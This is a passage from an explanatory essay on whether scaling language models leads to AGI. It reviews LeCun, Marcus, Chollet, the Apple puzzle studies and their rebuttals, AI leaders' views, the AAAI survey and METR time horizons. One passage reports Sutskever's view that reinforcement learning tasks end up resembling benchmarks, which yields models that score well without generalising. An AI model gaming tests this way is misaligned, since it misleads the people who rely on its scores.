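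The most important assumption in LeCun's argument is that a model never recovers from an error. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, but once off track has a 10% chance per step of noticing and getting back. In the long run it is on track 91% of the time, whereas the probability in LeCun's formula falls to zero as the answer gets longer. Miranda proposes checking which of the two patterns real systems follow when a program verifies their work. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a forum discussion, points out that a model using chain of thought can write down a wrong answer, spot the mistake and replace it, so the risk of a wrong final answer can fall as well as rise along the way. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal version of LeCun's argument, rules this out by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier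 error.

As LeCun words it, a token is an error only if no correct answer can follow it. A reasoning model that corrects a slip has not made an error in this sense, so e, the error rate per token, may be far lower than the rate of visible slips. The formula still holds, but it predicts very little until someone measures e.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue that only a few tokens matter much. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 such tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are safe, the answer is right 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens carried that risk. But if the share stayed at 9% as answers got longer, accuracy would still decay exponentially, only more slowly. Avoiding exponential decay requires the number of key tokens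 to grow more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize but did not measure.

When errors depend on one another, accuracy can also fall faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did repetitive tasks almost perfectly up to a certain length, after which their accuracy fell faster than exponentially.

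*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models fail at long tasks partly because their earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes. The researchers gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. The researchers then put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals a model saw, the more mistakes it made at turn 100, and this effect was no weaker in larger models.

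Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, and they managed far longer tasks in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 more than 2,100. So LeCun was right that plain token-by-token output goes wrong, but further training of the same kind of model and more inference compute fixed the problem without the major redesign he called for.

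Sinha and colleagues also use his formula to argue for scaling. If every step succeeds with probability p, the longest task a model completes half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so raising accuracy by less than one percentage point lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

LeCun also objected to token-by-token output because an LLM spends the same computation on every token, so a hard question gets no more computation than an easy one unless its answer is longer. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that systems able to plan their answers would appear within a few years, but that their blueprint would be extremely different from an LLM's. Reasoning models largely meet his objection by writing longer chains of thought for harder questions, though they still produce one token at a time.

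### What a child sees and what text leaves out

In his second argument, LeCun compares the amount of data in the text that trains an LLM with the amount a child has seen by the age of four. 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a November report on a Chinese news site, gives his current figures. Almost all the public text on the internet comes to 20 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second. Both totals are near 100 terabytes.

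His figures in 2024 were quite different:

| | 2024 lecture | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 20–30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 60–90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100 |
| Flow through the optic nerve | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Child's visual input by age four | About 1,150 terabytes | About 115 terabytes |
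| Child's data compared with the LLM's | More than 50 times as much | About the same |

LeCun concludes from both versions that training on text alone will never reach human-level intelligence, but only the first implied that LLMs were short of data. If a child and an LLM receive the same number of bytes and the child understands the physical world better, the difference must come from what the bytes contain or how each learns.

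In 2024 the interviewer Lex Fridman put the usual objection to him, that bytes are a poor measure because language is already compressed, whereas vision is full of repetition. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing. People born blind also grow up with ordinary human intelligence, which they could not do if it depended on 100 terabytes of visual data.

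LeCun accepts that visual data is more redundant than text but thinks this helps his case, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to discover, and redundant data has more of them. Text has lost most of that structure. He answers the point about blindness by saying that touch carries about as much data as sight. That deals with the objection about vision, but it also means that no particular sense is essential, only some rich contact with the world. He allows that even a simulated world might be enough.

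The main disagreement is over what text leaves out. Fridman suggested that a model could pick up gravity from enough jokes about dropped mugs. LeCun replied that people don't write down what everyone knows, and that most of what babies learn about objects is "just not present in text." An LLM trained on text can learn that nobody gets from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but LeCun expects it to fail on less familiar cases, where a person would fall back on physical experience. Supporters of scaling expect the opposite, because unstated facts affect which words come next and a model has to work them out to predict those words. The byte counts cannot settle which side is right, and researchers have looked for evidence inside the models.

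Developers also no longer train models only on text. Google has trained its Gemini models on text, images, audio and video since the first version in 2023. LeCun told Fridman that the vision-language models of the time were "hacks", because most of them converted an image into something like tokens and passed it to a language model. He thought developers were using language to make up for poor vision systems, and that this would not give a machine even a cat's understanding of the world. His objection to today's models is therefore more about how they learn from images than about a lack of images.

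### Predicting in an abstract space

An LLM has a finite vocabulary, so it can deal with uncertainty by giving every possible next token a probability. According to LeCun, nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera pans across a room, a model may reasonably predict a wall and a lamp, but it cannot predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. LeCun's group at Meta spent about ten years training systems to fill in missing pixels, hoping they would learn how the world works, and he describes the effort as "a complete failure."

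His 2026 position follows from this. In February he told the India AI Impact Summit that generative methods work for language because it is discrete, but "fail for continuous, noisy data," as the Hindustan Times reported. He also now accepts that LLMs are strong in code and mathematics, though his 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things they were not good for. The new position fits what LLMs have done since then much better, and it concedes much of what he had once said they could not do.

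LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It is a way to train a world model that predicts a summary of what happens next and ignores the pixels. He described the procedure to Fridman roughly as follows:

1. Take a video clip and make a damaged copy, for instance by blanking out the same region in 16 consecutive frames.
2. Run both versions through encoders, neural networks that turn each clip into a list of numbers called a representation.
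3. Train another network, the predictor, to work out the representation of the full clip from that of the damaged one.
4. Measure the error between the two representations, without ever reconstructing the missing pixels.

Because the system only has to predict the representation, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. LeCun's example is a self-driving car on a windy day. The positions of the leaves on the trees are close to random and don't matter to the driver, so a good encoder records only that the leaves are moving. A model that generated pixels would use much of its capacity on the leaves' positions.

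This procedure can fail if the encoder produces the same numbers for every clip, because the prediction is then always perfect but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Older methods prevent it by showing the system pairs of different images and pushing their representations apart, which works badly when the representations are large. Newer methods add a penalty when the representations stop varying between examples, or train only the encoder that receives the damaged clip and let the other one follow it.

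To turn this into a world model, developers also give the predictor an action. A system that receives the view from a car and is told that the driver has turned the wheel 10 degrees to the right should predict a summary of the next view. It can then plan by predicting where a sequence of actions would lead and adjusting the sequence until the predicted result is close to the goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, using handwritten equations of motion. LeCun wants the machine to learn its own equivalent of those equations from observation.

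In 2024 LeCun acknowledged that nobody knew how to train a system to learn on its own how to plan at several levels of detail. Someone travelling from New York to Paris, for example, plans to reach the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which in turn requires standing up from the chair. They do not plan the whole trip one muscle movement at a time.

LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, after telling Mark Zuckerberg of his decision in November 2025. He has raised a reported $1 billion in seed funding, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The company aims to build systems that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, can reason and plan, and remain controllable.

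The main published evidence for JEPA comes from LeCun's years at Meta. V-JEPA, trained on video in this way, learned representations that a simple classifier could use to identify the action in a clip. Early results also suggested that it could distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes or changes shape. Its successor, V-JEPA 2 (2025), learned from more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. It could then plan simple movements, such as picking up an object and putting it elsewhere, in laboratories that were not in its training data. This shows that planning in an abstract space works for short physical tasks, but these are still much simpler than clearing a dinner table.

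LeCun's case against LLMs doesn't depend on JEPA succeeding, but his claim that world models are the only way forward is harder to defend. In February he said that agents cannot exist unless they can predict the consequences of their actions, and that LLMs cannot do this. Yet LLM-based programming agents such as Claude Code exist. LeCun could answer that a programming agent needs little foresight because it can run the code and see what happens. A robot holding a glass can't experiment as freely, so physical tasks are a better test of his argument than software.

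### Gary Marcus and the missing rules

Marcus traces his argument to a 1998 experiment, which he describes in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann. He trained small neural networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could repeat new even numbers but consistently failed on odd ones. In binary, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so the networks had never seen an example ending in 1. A person would have grasped the rule "repeat the input" and applied it to any number.

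Marcus says that neural networks are good at interpolation, which means filling in between known examples, but poor at extrapolation, which means applying a rule to cases unlike any in the training data. He believes that today's far larger networks still have this weakness.

Marcus's best-known statement of the case is *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. It describes several systems failing on unusual inputs. A self-driving Tesla failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the road. An image classifier labelled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper with the word "iPod" was stuck to it. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and the model continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

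Critics also complain that language models make false statements. A model that approximates how people use language will produce sentences that resemble true ones, whether or not they are true. Marcus cites Google research which found that enlarging such models made them more fluent but no more trustworthy.

Marcus proposes combining neural networks with the symbolic methods used in ordinary software. A program that contains the rule x = y + 2 gives the right answer for every value of y, including values nobody has tried. Symbolic programs are bad at recognising faces and voices, which networks are very good at, so he wants both in one system. He gives four reasons for including symbols: much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, networks struggled even with arithmetic, symbols are better for precise reasoning, and people cannot easily see why a network gave a particular answer.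 He points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined a network with a search through possible moves, and that a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries in a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack.

The essay's title is stronger than its text. Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits" and was "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns. He said without hedging that scaling was starting to falter on some measures, including truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and that predicting words was not the same as deep comprehension. But he did not say that deep learning was useless, that AI would stop improving or that researchers should drop neural networks. He also gave no date or figure for when the field would hit the wall. In the later interview, he described the essay as being about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That fits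 its argument but leaves out the "may" and the "perhaps", and the specific claim that scaling was already faltering on reasoning.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) make the same case four years later. They argue that scaling alone is not enough, point to large models' continuing problems with reliable symbolic reasoning, and call neurosymbolic AI the most promising path. They also call the field a "broad church", which makes their prediction hard to test, because an LLM that writes and runs a program could count as neurosymbolic too. Marcus credits symbolic tools with much of the recent progress.

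The simplest reply to the 1998 experiment is to include odd numbers in the training data. With enough text, very few questions differ much from everything in the training data, so a model can answer many of them by interpolating. Marcus would answer that there will always be more unusual cases. A model's proof of an open problem would be harder for him to explain, because that proof cannot already be in the training data. It might still be a new arrangement of familiar steps, but by that standard most human proofs are interpolation too.

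### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's objection applies to the evidence that both sides use. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. His measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from those it had encountered before. Skill is only the product of this process, and a very inefficient learner can still become highly skilled.

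On Chollet's definition, a program that has studied a hundred chess games is far more intelligent than one that plays equally well after studying a hundred million, though a tournament would rank them equal. At the extreme, a table listing the right answer to every question in an exam would get full marks without being able to learn anything. Developers can achieve a high score with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so the score alone does not show how well a system would cope with something new. LeCun makes a related point when he says that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours.

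The definition is hard to apply to LLMs. GPT-3 can learn a task from a few examples, which looks efficient, but it could do so only after training on 300 billion tokens. People also start with something inherited from evolution, and nobody has a common unit for comparing the two. Chollet's answer was to design puzzles that need very little prior knowledge. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid.

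The definition is a good guide to whether a machine learns as people do, but not to whether it will be useful. An employer who needs a contract checked doesn't much care how many contracts the model was trained on. Chollet's objection is therefore a strong argument that high scores don't prove human-like intelligence, but it gives little reason to doubt that capabilities will keep rising.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary test scores are misleading. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared results on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, possibly because the older questions, or discussions of them, were in the training data.

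### Apple's puzzles as a test case

Shojaee and colleagues, who worked at Apple, turned to puzzles for that reason. They could make a puzzle harder without changing its rules, and a simulator could check every move. They used four:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping.
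- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and gave them 25 attempts at each level of difficulty. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On moderately hard puzzles the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In Tower of Hanoi this happened at about eight disks, which take at least 255 moves.

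Reasoning models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help, even though they then only had to follow it. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that Claude failed sooner in River Crossing because larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, and Marcus would expect this kind of failure. The researchers concluded that current methods might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning."

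The objections came within days. Lawsen (2025) made three main points in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. The most damaging was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Apple's team had included these unsolvable puzzles and marked the models as failing them.

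Lawsen's point about output limits is weaker. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough to solve the puzzle with 12 disks, but most models failed with fewer than nine. Lawsen accepts this and argues instead that the models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, citing one output that ended the list early "to avoid making this too long." *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with no answers cut off and found that token limits were not the main cause of failure.

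The comment also reports that several models did very well when asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the models could have reproduced the program from their training data, since it is a standard exercise in programming courses. Still, the result shows that models that failed to list the moves could produce the method, and for most practical purposes the program is the better answer.

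Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They avoided long outputs by asking for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, when given only solvable puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

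Some of the apparent collapse in Tower of Hanoi may be arithmetic. Each additional disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model makes a mistake in 0.5% of its moves and never corrects one, LeCun's formula gives these results:

| Disks | Minimum moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

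Plotted against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden loss of the ability to reason, although the model is equally reliable throughout. Sinha and colleagues interpret Apple's result this way, as a failure to carry out a known plan, because the models began correctly and went wrong later. This interpretation would also explain why giving the models the method made no difference. It doesn't explain why the models produced less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, or why Claude went wrong within 50 moves on 12 disks after making more than 100 correct moves on 10.

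Later work has focused on execution. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and compares ways of carrying it out without outside tools. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had already solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They split the task so that each call to the model handled one move and included only the information needed for it. Their program requested each move several times, discarded badly formed replies, and accepted an answer once it led by a set number of votes.

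The voting works because it shrinks errors very quickly. If the model is right with probability p and an answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance of accepting the right one is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

as long as the votes are independent. With p at 99% and a lead of four, the program accepts a wrong move about once in 96 million. That gives a 99% chance of getting through all the moves. Without voting, the same model would usually make a mistake within the first hundred. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without reasoning were good enough.

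This result shows that LLM errors need not pile up over a long task. It is weaker evidence about human-like intelligence, because people had already divided the task into steps, and an ordinary program kept track of the disks and counted the votes. Marcus could fairly call that system a hybrid. Real projects rarely come already divided into steps, and finding the right steps is a large part of the work.

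The models that failed on Apple's puzzles are also old now. GPT-5, released two months after the study, carried out more than 2,100 steps of Sinha's addition task in one go. The Tower of Hanoi with eleven disks takes 2,047 moves, so a model as reliable at Hanoi as GPT-5 was at addition would get well past the point where the models Apple tested failed.

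## AI leaders who say scale needs new ideas

Several people who helped build language models take a position between those of Yann LeCun, who calls the models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and Dario Amodei, who expects more resources to get them most of the way there. They think scaling has worked and that human-level AI may be near, but that reaching it will take at least one more discovery. Developers can use a scaling law to estimate how much ten times the compute will lower the loss, but they have no similar way to predict when someone will make that discovery.

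Shortly after his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever wrote on X that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing.

### From giant models to an age of research

Sam Altman said something that sounded similar as early as April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. He told an audience at MIT that the era of "these giant models" was ending and that developers would improve them in other ways, as Meyer (2023) reported in Fortune. According to the news site The Decoder, Altman compared the race for parameters to chip makers' race for faster clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. Today's phone chips are far more powerful than those processors, and their clock speed hardly matters. So he was rejecting size as the measure of a model, not admitting that scaling was over. Rejecting that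 measure was reasonable, since Chinchilla had beaten a model four times as large a year earlier.

At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would end because computing power keeps growing but the supply of data doesn't, since there is only one internet. He later told Patel that researchers tried many ideas on small computers from 2012 to 2020, and that everyone scaled the same recipe from about 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers."

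Sutskever thinks ideas are now the bottleneck because the important ones needed little compute. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 chips, which he equates to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small experiment can therefore produce the right idea without showing that it is right, so a laboratory with 50 candidates still needs a lot of compute to choose among them.

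Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants developers to push scaling as far as it will go but thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. At Davos in January 2026, he said the missing pieces were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. He still gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. He meant agents that a company could employ like an intern, and he said that existing ones lacked too much for that, including the ability to remember what someone had told them. He changed his mind about programming, writing in February 2026 that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. Yann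 Dubois, who helps lead post-training at OpenAI, also dates the change to December. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* (2026), he says that the models improved steadily but became reliable enough to trust with much of the company's work at about that time. Karpathy's ten-year forecast covered much more than code and could still be right, but coding, an important part of it, arrived early.

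Richard Sutton is the most radical of the five, and his view is closer to LeCun's than to Hassabis's. He told Patel in September 2025 that an LLM learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. He argued that without a goal, there is no standard for whether the model did the right thing. He wants systems that learn from their own experience throughout their lives, with no separate training phase, and he suspects that LLMs, because they depend on human writing, will become another example of the pattern described in *The Bitter Lesson*. According to Marcus's *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Sutton again raised serious concerns about current methods in his NeurIPS keynote that December.

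Reinforcement learning already gives LLMs goals of a kind, since a model trained to make programs pass tests gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Sutton's objection is therefore stronger against pretraining than against the models that companies now sell. But those models still stop learning when training ends, and Hassabis, Karpathy and Sutskever share that part of his criticism.

### Learning from few examples

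Sample efficiency means learning a lot from little data. Sutskever says a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data a model sees in pretraining. The teenager knows much less, he says, but understands it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes models make.

Evolution is one explanation for why people learn some skills so quickly. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but with eyes and reflexes that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this explanation for sight and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have built in. People also learn those quickly and reliably, so he concludes that they have a better learning method than current AI models, and that a machine could have one too.

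One weakness in the argument is that evolution may have given people general abilities, such as language and abstraction, that mathematics also uses. Sutskever himself says neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make them harder to match. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but cannot discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

He uses the same weakness to explain why models do better on tests than at work. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Models resemble the first student, he says, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. Developers also tend, perhaps unintentionally, to design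 reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. The resulting model can win contests but still introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

A partial remedy is a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Similarly, a model with a good value function could learn from a dead end when it recognised one, before its final answer was graded. Sutskever expects this to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but says that developers could get the same results without it, only more slowly. He regards poor generalisation as the deeper problem.

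Some improvements in models are easily mistaken for progress on sample efficiency. Dubois reports that GPT-5.5 runs about twice as fast on most tasks, partly because it thinks for less time to reach the same accuracy. That makes it more efficient at answering but doesn't reduce the data it needs to learn. The proofs that models produced in 2026 don't establish whether sample efficiency has improved either because, as Chollet argues, skill alone doesn't show how much practice it took.

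### Learning after training ends

Continual learning means that a model keeps acquiring knowledge and skills while people use it. An ordinary LLM doesn't do this because its parameters stay fixed after training. Whatever a user tells it goes into the context, the text it can use while answering, and that information is lost when the conversation ends unless other software saves it. Developers can't simply keep training a model while people use it, because the same parameters store everything it has learned, and adjusting them for a new task can worsen its performance on old ones. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting.

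Sutskever thinks the term AGI has led people to overlook how much this matters. By the usual definition, he says, a person is not an AGI, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on learning it when needed. He imagines a superintelligence as an eager and very gifted 15-year-old who sets out to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of such a model could learn many different jobs at once and pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. If so, this one discovery could increase capability much more than the earlier trend would suggest. Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years, a wide range that mostly reflects how hard it is to predict when discoveries will happen.

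Companies have worked on substitutes. In December 2025 Altman predicted that the next big breakthrough would be "infinite, perfect memory", and The Independent reported that OpenAI was working towards it in 2026. An assistant that remembers every detail of someone's life would be useful, but remembering is only part of learning. A new employee could keep perfect notes of every correction and still not get better at the job.

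This group and Amodei disagree mainly about how much models can achieve with notes and long contexts. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei argued that models might get most of the way without continual learning, because training on many tasks generalises and a model can learn a lot from a long context. He regarded longer contexts as an engineering problem, and thought there was a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two anyway. He may well be right about tasks that take days, since everything relevant can fit in the context, but jobs in which someone improves over years are a harder test of his view.

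The most ambitious claim of 2026 concerns Sutskever's company, SSI. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* described a model that updates its parameters while reading a document. Doing this without catastrophic forgetting would be full continual learning. The evidence is poor. An investor said a launch was close, and a Toronto researcher wrote on X that a model from an unnamed company knew everything he had written in 15 years. A model with a very long context, or one that searched his old writing, could have given him the same impression. Sutskever had not commented. Earlier in the year, the introduction to Dubois's interview listed continual learning among the big unsolved problems.

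### Leaders who expect current methods to suffice

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, does not share these doubts. He says of the debate over how far text models can go that "we have definitively answered that question" and that they will reach AGI (Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, 2026). OpenAI has acted on this belief by giving up video generation to free compute for other work. Jakub Pachocki aimed for an AI with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028, The Decoder reported. His plan also relies on continued scaling of deep learning, especially of the compute models use while reasoning.

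When OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, Brockman went further and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He cited solutions to century-old mathematics problems and the model's usefulness in the economy and personal life. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports his claim alongside OpenAI's own definition of AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman's examples don't show that Astra meets this definition. A few days earlier, Altman had come close to dismissing the term "AGI" as marketing.

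Altman's position is unclear. In January 2025 he claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. In March 2026, when asked which undervalued area of AI resembled OpenAI in 2016, he said he would bet that somebody could find a new architecture as much better than the transformer as the transformer was than the older LSTM. He said models were now good enough to help look for it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat, but Altman did not say that AGI depended on a new architecture. In June he told an audience at Stanford that betting against LLM scaling "feels quite misguided", according to The Decoder, although he granted that world models matter for robotics. These remarks are consistent if he thinks that scaling will work and that a better architecture would work faster, which would put him closer to Amodei than to Sutskever.

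### What each side has to gain

Altman, Brockman and Amodei sell scaled models and need investors to pay for more computers, so they have a reason to say that compute reliably produces intelligence. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

AI leaders who say scale needs new ideas often have companies searching for those ideas. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites figures from The Economist showing that 29 new research laboratories had raised $23 billion, while fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. SSI's reported funding rose from $3 billion at the time of Sutskever's interview to $8 billion by October 2026, including $5 billion from the chip maker Nvidia. Sutskever had told Patel that SSI already had enough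 compute to prove its ideas, partly because it spent nothing on serving customers. Still, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported in July that the company would get more compute.

Remarks that go against a speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. Hassabis sells Gemini and still says it lacks basic abilities. Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft rents out computing power, said in late 2024 that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and welcomed some scepticism about them. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes Nadella to support his own case, though Nadella went on to recommend scaling the time models spend reasoning.

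### The AAAI survey

Most AI researchers do not run either kind of company. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and 475 people responded. AAAI (2025) found that 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

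People quote the finding that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed the wording to scaling up large language models, and its headline made the result sound final. Someone who agrees with Hassabis that AGI needs one or two breakthroughs, and expects them by 2030, could have given the same answer as someone who thinks AGI is a century away.

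The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and about 55% chose reasoning but only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. If the share for AGI fell in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered. They were probably more interested in the subject and may not have been typical of the field. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, a view much closer to Marcus's than to that of the companies building LLMs.

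Academics also have interests, since a field that needs new ideas needs more academic research. The report's date matters more, because AAAI published it in March 2025, when reasoning models were only months old. The respondents were therefore judging earlier "current approaches" than the ones developers were scaling by the end of 2026.

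## Whether progress has slowed down or sped up

In November 2024, news outlets began reporting that the largest new training runs had disappointed the companies behind them. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and cheaper reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming. GPT-5 followed in August, after more than two years of anticipation, and many users and commentators called it a minor upgrade. By then, the idea that AI progress had stalled was common well beyond long-standing critics.

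### What the wall consisted of

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, can be used to check these impressions. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, at 138, the highest score until then for a model without reasoning training. GPT-4.5 looked weak because OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had reached 143 ten weeks earlier. Models without reasoning training were gaining about 6 points a year, and GPT-4.5 kept to that pace. But the index does not account for cost, so a model can keep to that pace even if it improved less per unit of compute than its developers had hoped.

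GPT-5 scored 150, 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 above o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Most of the improvement over GPT-4 had already appeared in models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimated that GPT-5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. That increase took 113 days, which implies a doubling about every 197 days, close to the pace METR had measured since 2019. When tdo (2025) posted the two estimates on the forum LessWrong, in *tdko's Shortform*, one reader took them as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that forecast much faster growth.

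GPT-5 fell short of the most aggressive forecasts but kept up with the long-run trend. The claim of a general stall was based on small improvements between releases, and the later scores contradict it. The narrower claim about pretraining is better supported, because the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed over the same period.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's measure, the time horizon, is behind the best-known graph of AI progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which goes roughly as follows:

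1. Collect well-defined software tasks that a program can score. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. The longest take about 30 hours.
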